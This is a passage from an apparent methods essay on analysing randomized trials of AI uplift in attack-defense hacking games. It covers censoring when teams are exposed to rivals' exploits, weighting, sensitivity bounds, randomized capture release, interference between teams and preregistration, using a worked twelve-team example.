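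*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) discusses competing events, which make the event of interest impossible, as exposure does here by definition. The simple count, which uses no censoring, is still valid for estimating AI's total effect, including any effect it has by changing when teams are exposed. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps people find flaws are usually more interested in its effect on discovery if exposure never interrupted anyone, which the comparison gives when censoring is used.

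### The twelve teams with exposure times

The next table adds the times. Attackers in this game don't hit every rival at once, so exposure comes at different hours.

| Team | AI | Clock stops at | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 hour | Own discovery |
| 2 | Yes | 2 hours | Own discovery |
| 3 | Yes | 3 hours | Exposure, then replay |
| 4 | Yes | 4 hours | Own discovery |
| 5 | Yes | 5 hours | Own discovery |
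| 6 | Yes | 6 hours | Exposure, then replay |
| 7 | No | 1.5 hours | Exposure, then replay |
| 8 | No | 2 hours | Exposure, then replay |
| 9 | No | 2.5 hours | Exposure, then replay |
| 10 | No | 3 hours | Own discovery |
| 11 | No | 5 hours | Undetermined |
| 12 | No | 6 hours | Exposure, but never scored |

Team 11 received a capture at hour five and had a working exploit either by then or very soon after. The version history is missing, so nobody can establish whether the capture or the exploit came first.

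The usual method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each discovery, the researcher works out what share of the teams still searching did not make it, then multiplies these shares together. For the AI arm, the share still without a discovery after five hours is

5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9,

so an estimated 78% of AI teams would find the flaw within five hours.

In the other arm, exposure removed three teams before anyone had found the flaw, leaving three still searching at hour three, when one of them found it. If team 11 copied its exploit, the estimate is therefore one in three, or 33%. This amounts to assuming that the three copiers would have done as well as the three teams that kept searching, and so would have made one discovery among them. Adding team 10's discovery gives two out of six.

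The gap is now 44 points instead of 50, because the simple count treated the early copiers as having no chance of success. The result also depends much more on Team 11, whose version history is missing. If Team 11 found the flaw itself, two of the three teams in its arm that kept searching succeeded, so the estimate for that arm rises to 67% and the gap falls to 11 points. That would change the gap by 33 points, compared with 17 in the simple count.

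A less fragile summary is the average time a team spends without its own discovery during the first five hours, counting five hours for a team that doesn't make one. This restricted mean, which Hong and colleagues also used, is 3.6 hours with AI and 4.3 without, a difference of about 43 minutes. Team 11's classification doesn't affect the result because the team contributes exactly five hours either way.

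### When exposure is related to a team's prospects

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if exposed teams would otherwise have done as well as the teams in their arm that were still searching. If not, the censoring is informative. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from an HIV-prevention trial in Tanzania, which censored 165 of its 821 women when they became pregnant. Unprotected sex can lead to both pregnancy and infection, so these women were probably at higher risk of HIV than those who remained.

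In a hacking game, attackers may concentrate on weak teams. The teams still searching are then stronger than the ones that dropped out of the count, and the method overestimates the weak teams' chances of discovery by setting them equal to the strong teams' chances. If this happens mainly among teams without AI, their estimated discovery rate is too high and AI's benefit looks too small.

Early patching by AI teams would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A patch can stop an attack at its first step, so the capture contains only a fragment of the exploit and the clock keeps running. Teams that patch early are probably also closest to an exploit of their own. The AI teams that are exposed would then be the weaker ones in their arm, and the arm's estimate would be too high.

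AI teams may also read captures better. This matters most if the researcher stops counting a team's time when it uses a capture instead of when the capture arrives. The count would stop almost at once for an AI team that reads each capture within ten minutes, while a team that didn't look for two hours would get two extra hours to find the flaw. Using the arrival time removes this difference, but the analysis will then miss any real discovery made after exposure by a team that ignores its captures. That probably happens more often in the arm that reads less.

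Differences in difficulty between flaws can also bias the estimate, even if attackers treat every team alike. Suppose one flaw is so easy that every team would find it by hour four, but a fast team finds it and exposes all the others to its exploit at hour two. Nobody finds a second, much harder flaw all day. A researcher who pools the two flaws will see a few early discoveries followed by hours of failure, and conclude that the exposed teams were unlikely to find the easy flaw themselves. Each flaw therefore needs its own curve, and the researcher can average the curves afterwards.

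Researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing exposed teams with teams still searching on past results, performance in a solo phase, and how far their saved code had progressed when the exposed teams were exposed. A clear difference shows that the assumption is wrong, but similar figures don't prove it right. As Jackson and colleagues stress, the data can't settle whether it holds because nobody observes what censored participants would have done.

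### Adjusting for measured differences

If the researcher knows why some teams were exposed sooner, weighting can correct for it. Suppose 20 teams in one arm, ten strong and ten weak, are still searching at hour three. Attacks then expose two of the strong teams and six of the weak ones. Six of the eight remaining strong teams and one of the four remaining weak teams find the flaw by hour six, for a total of 7 of 12, or 58%.

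The weak teams are underrepresented among those twelve. *Inverse probability of censoring weighting* divides each team's result by its chance of remaining unexposed, a construction that *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (2026) sets out. Strong teams had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 teams. Weak teams had a 40% chance, so each counts as 2.5. The estimate becomes

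(6 × 1.25 + 1 × 2.5) / 20 = 50%,

which is the right answer if the exposed teams would have done as well as others of the same strength.

The adjustment works only if the measured characteristics explain the censoring, a condition that *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces to the statistician who developed the method. If attackers chose their targets based on something nobody recorded, *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) warns that there is no general guarantee that either weighting or modeling will fix the estimate. Weighting also fails if every weak team was exposed, which could easily happen with six teams in an arm, because there would be no unexposed weak teams to represent the exposed ones.

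Cancer researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, because patients in a trial's control group often switch to the new drug. *Causal inference for long-term survival in randomised trials with treatment switching* cautions that all the available adjustments rest on strong assumptions that nobody can fully test, and that seemingly harmless choices in applying them can change the results. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also saw analysis after the fact as a useful complement to good design, not a substitute for it.

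### Bounds for the unknown cases

Researchers can also show how much the estimate changes under different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues let the chance of the event jump up or down at the moment of censoring, fill in the missing times at random under that assumption, and repeat the analysis for a range of jumps. A rough version for the twelve teams varies the chance that each of the three teams without AI that copied early would have found the flaw by hour five. It treats team 11 as a replay and keeps the AI arm at 78%.

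| Chance assumed for each early copier | Discovery without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 61 points |
| 1/3 (the Kaplan–Meier assumption) | 33% | 44 points |
| 2/3 | 50% | 28 points |
| 1 | 67% | 11 points |

The widest bounds come from assuming nothing about whether the uncertain teams found the flaw within five hours. In the AI arm, four teams certainly found it by then, team 6 certainly didn't, and team 3 might have, so the rate lies between 67% and 83%. In the other arm, team 10 found it, team 12 didn't, and the remaining four are unknown, so the rate lies between 17% and 83%. The AI arm's rate minus the other arm's could therefore be from −17 to 67 percentage points.

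Better records would show whether team 11 copied its exploit, but not what teams 3, 7, 8 and 9 would have found without the interruption. Adding more teams would not narrow these bounds, because their width depends on the share of teams with unknown outcomes. Narrowing them would require less or later exposure.

### Releasing captures at random times

Within each arm, organizers could randomly assign teams to receive their captures of a service after two, four or six hours, so that the timing of exposure is unrelated to skill. They shouldn't announce the times, since a team that expects captures soon might stop searching and wait.

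Suppose each arm has 60 teams, with 20 randomly assigned to each release time of two, four or six hours. The researcher can use all 60 to estimate discovery within two hours, the 40 with release times of four or six hours to estimate discovery within four hours, and the 20 with a release time of six hours to estimate discovery within six hours. None of these teams could have read a rival's exploit before the cutoff, and random assignment makes them comparable with the rest of their arm. The researcher must group teams by their assigned release time, whether or not a rival had attacked them by then, because the attackers' choices would otherwise bias the comparison again.

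Random release has the same drawbacks as any other delay, and its estimates for the later hours are based on fewer teams. It is still the most convincing of these remedies for a game in which teams eventually get their traffic, because the researcher doesn't have to guess why some teams were exposed earlier than others.

### Accounting for rivals with AI

Censoring deals with the arrival of a copied exploit, but rivals with AI can affect a team in other ways, for instance by attacking so often that the team spends the day patching. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) provides a general way to study such effects. Its central idea is the exposure mapping, a rule that takes the full list of who received the treatment and facts about one participant, and returns that participant's condition. "Exposure" here means a condition such as "no AI,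 and two possible attackers with AI", not the arrival of a capture.

They tested the approach on friendship networks from American schools, simulating a treatment given to a tenth of the students that also affected their friends. Students with more friends were more likely to have a treated friend, and participation in after-school activities, the outcome, also varied with number of friends. A simple comparison of averages therefore confused the effect of having a treated friend with differences that were already there. In 500 simulated experiments, the 95% confidence interval from this comparison never contained the true effect. Weighting each student by the inverse of the probability of being in the condition they were in removed the bias. The researchers could calculate those probabilities because they knew how the treatment had been assigned.

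An ordinary attack-defense game leaves little to compare in this way, because every team can attack every other. If six of twelve teams have AI, each team without AI has exactly six rivals with it. Organizers could create variation by restricting who can attack whom. If only one randomly chosen rival can attack a team without AI, the chance that this rival has no AI either is 5/11, or 45%. If three randomly chosen rivals can attack the team, the chance that none has AI is 6%. When estimating how teams without AI do when no attacker has it, the researcher would give a team with three such attackers 7.5 times the weight of a team with one, because its chance of having no attacker with AI was 7.5 times smaller.

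The mapping also has to describe the game reasonably well. A simple count of rivals with AI, for instance, ignores how strong they are. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) points out that a mapping both defines the effect and describes how it comes about, and that errors matter in the description. Aronow and Samii show that if the count is too crude, the estimate becomes an average over the situations that the mapping groups together. That average may still be useful, but it depends on the mix of teams and may not apply to another tournament.

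### How much the data can show

Testing several vulnerabilities per service can make a trial look larger than it is. Twelve teams facing five services with two flaws each produce 120 results, but these are not independent. A team that finds one flaw has already read much of the code around the other, or may have run out of time to look for it. With a correlation of 0.3, ten results from one team are equivalent to fewer than three independent results under the design-effect formula. Captured traffic can also give a team clues to a second flaw nearby, so reviewers should note when an exploit for one flaw reveals part of the code that contains another.

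Yu and colleagues found that people using the same AI model tend to attack in similar ways, so if the model misses a flaw, most teams in the AI arm may miss it too. Adding more teams with that model would not show whether a different model would have done better.

Even if the twelve teams were independent, their results would be weak evidence that AI had an effect. Four teams in one arm and one in the other discovered exploits themselves, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.24 for that difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. If organizers assign AI to whole games, a test based only on that assignment can't reach 0.005 with fewer than six games per arm, even if every game with AI has a better result than every game without it.

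The confidence intervals of Aronow and Samii require that changing one participant's treatment affects only a limited number of others. Their field study met this condition because it covered 56 schools and assumed that effects stayed within each school. A single game where everyone can attack everyone does not meet it, so researchers need to run more games rather than add teams to the same one.

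*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing whether uplift occurred. This makes sense for a single tournament, where the timelines and version histories may be more informative than a p-value. It is less persuasive for a larger trial, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how big the effect might be, and a range is more useful for that than a description alone.

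### What to fix in advance and what to report

Most of the choices above can move the result by tens of points, so researchers should settle them in a public plan before the game:

- the primary outcome, the time limit for it, and whether an adapted replay counts
- the event that stops the clock, normally the delivery of the first capture containing a working exploit
- the rules for undetermined cases and for discoveries made soon after exposure
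- the team characteristics used for weighting, taken only from records that both arms have
- the range of assumptions about what exposed teams would have done
- the unit for calculating uncertainty, and how to combine flaws and services

Hong and colleagues found that their registered test was unsuitable because so few participants finished, and they replaced it before learning who had been in which group. A hacking trial can similarly finish classifying the exploits and settle its analysis plan before anyone matches the classified exploits to the trial arms. Every team should also be analyzed in the arm it was randomly assigned to, even if it hardly used its AI.

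The report should give the exposure rate in each arm, the share of successes that were replays, and the result under each definition of the outcome. For the twelve teams, it would look like this:

| | With AI | Without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed before having their own exploit | 2 of 6 | 4 or 5 of 6 | |
| Share of successes replayed | 33% | 60% or 80% | |
| Any working exploit | 100% | 83% | 17 points |
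| Own discovery, simple count | 67% | 17% or 33% | 50 or 33 points |
| Own discovery within five hours, censored at exposure | 78% | 33% or 67% | 44 or 11 points |
| The same, with no assumption about unknown cases | 67% to 83% | 17% to 83% | −17 to 67 points |

Where a cell gives two figures, which one applies depends on how team 11 got its exploit. If the trial also measured total score or the speed of reuse, those results belong in the same table.
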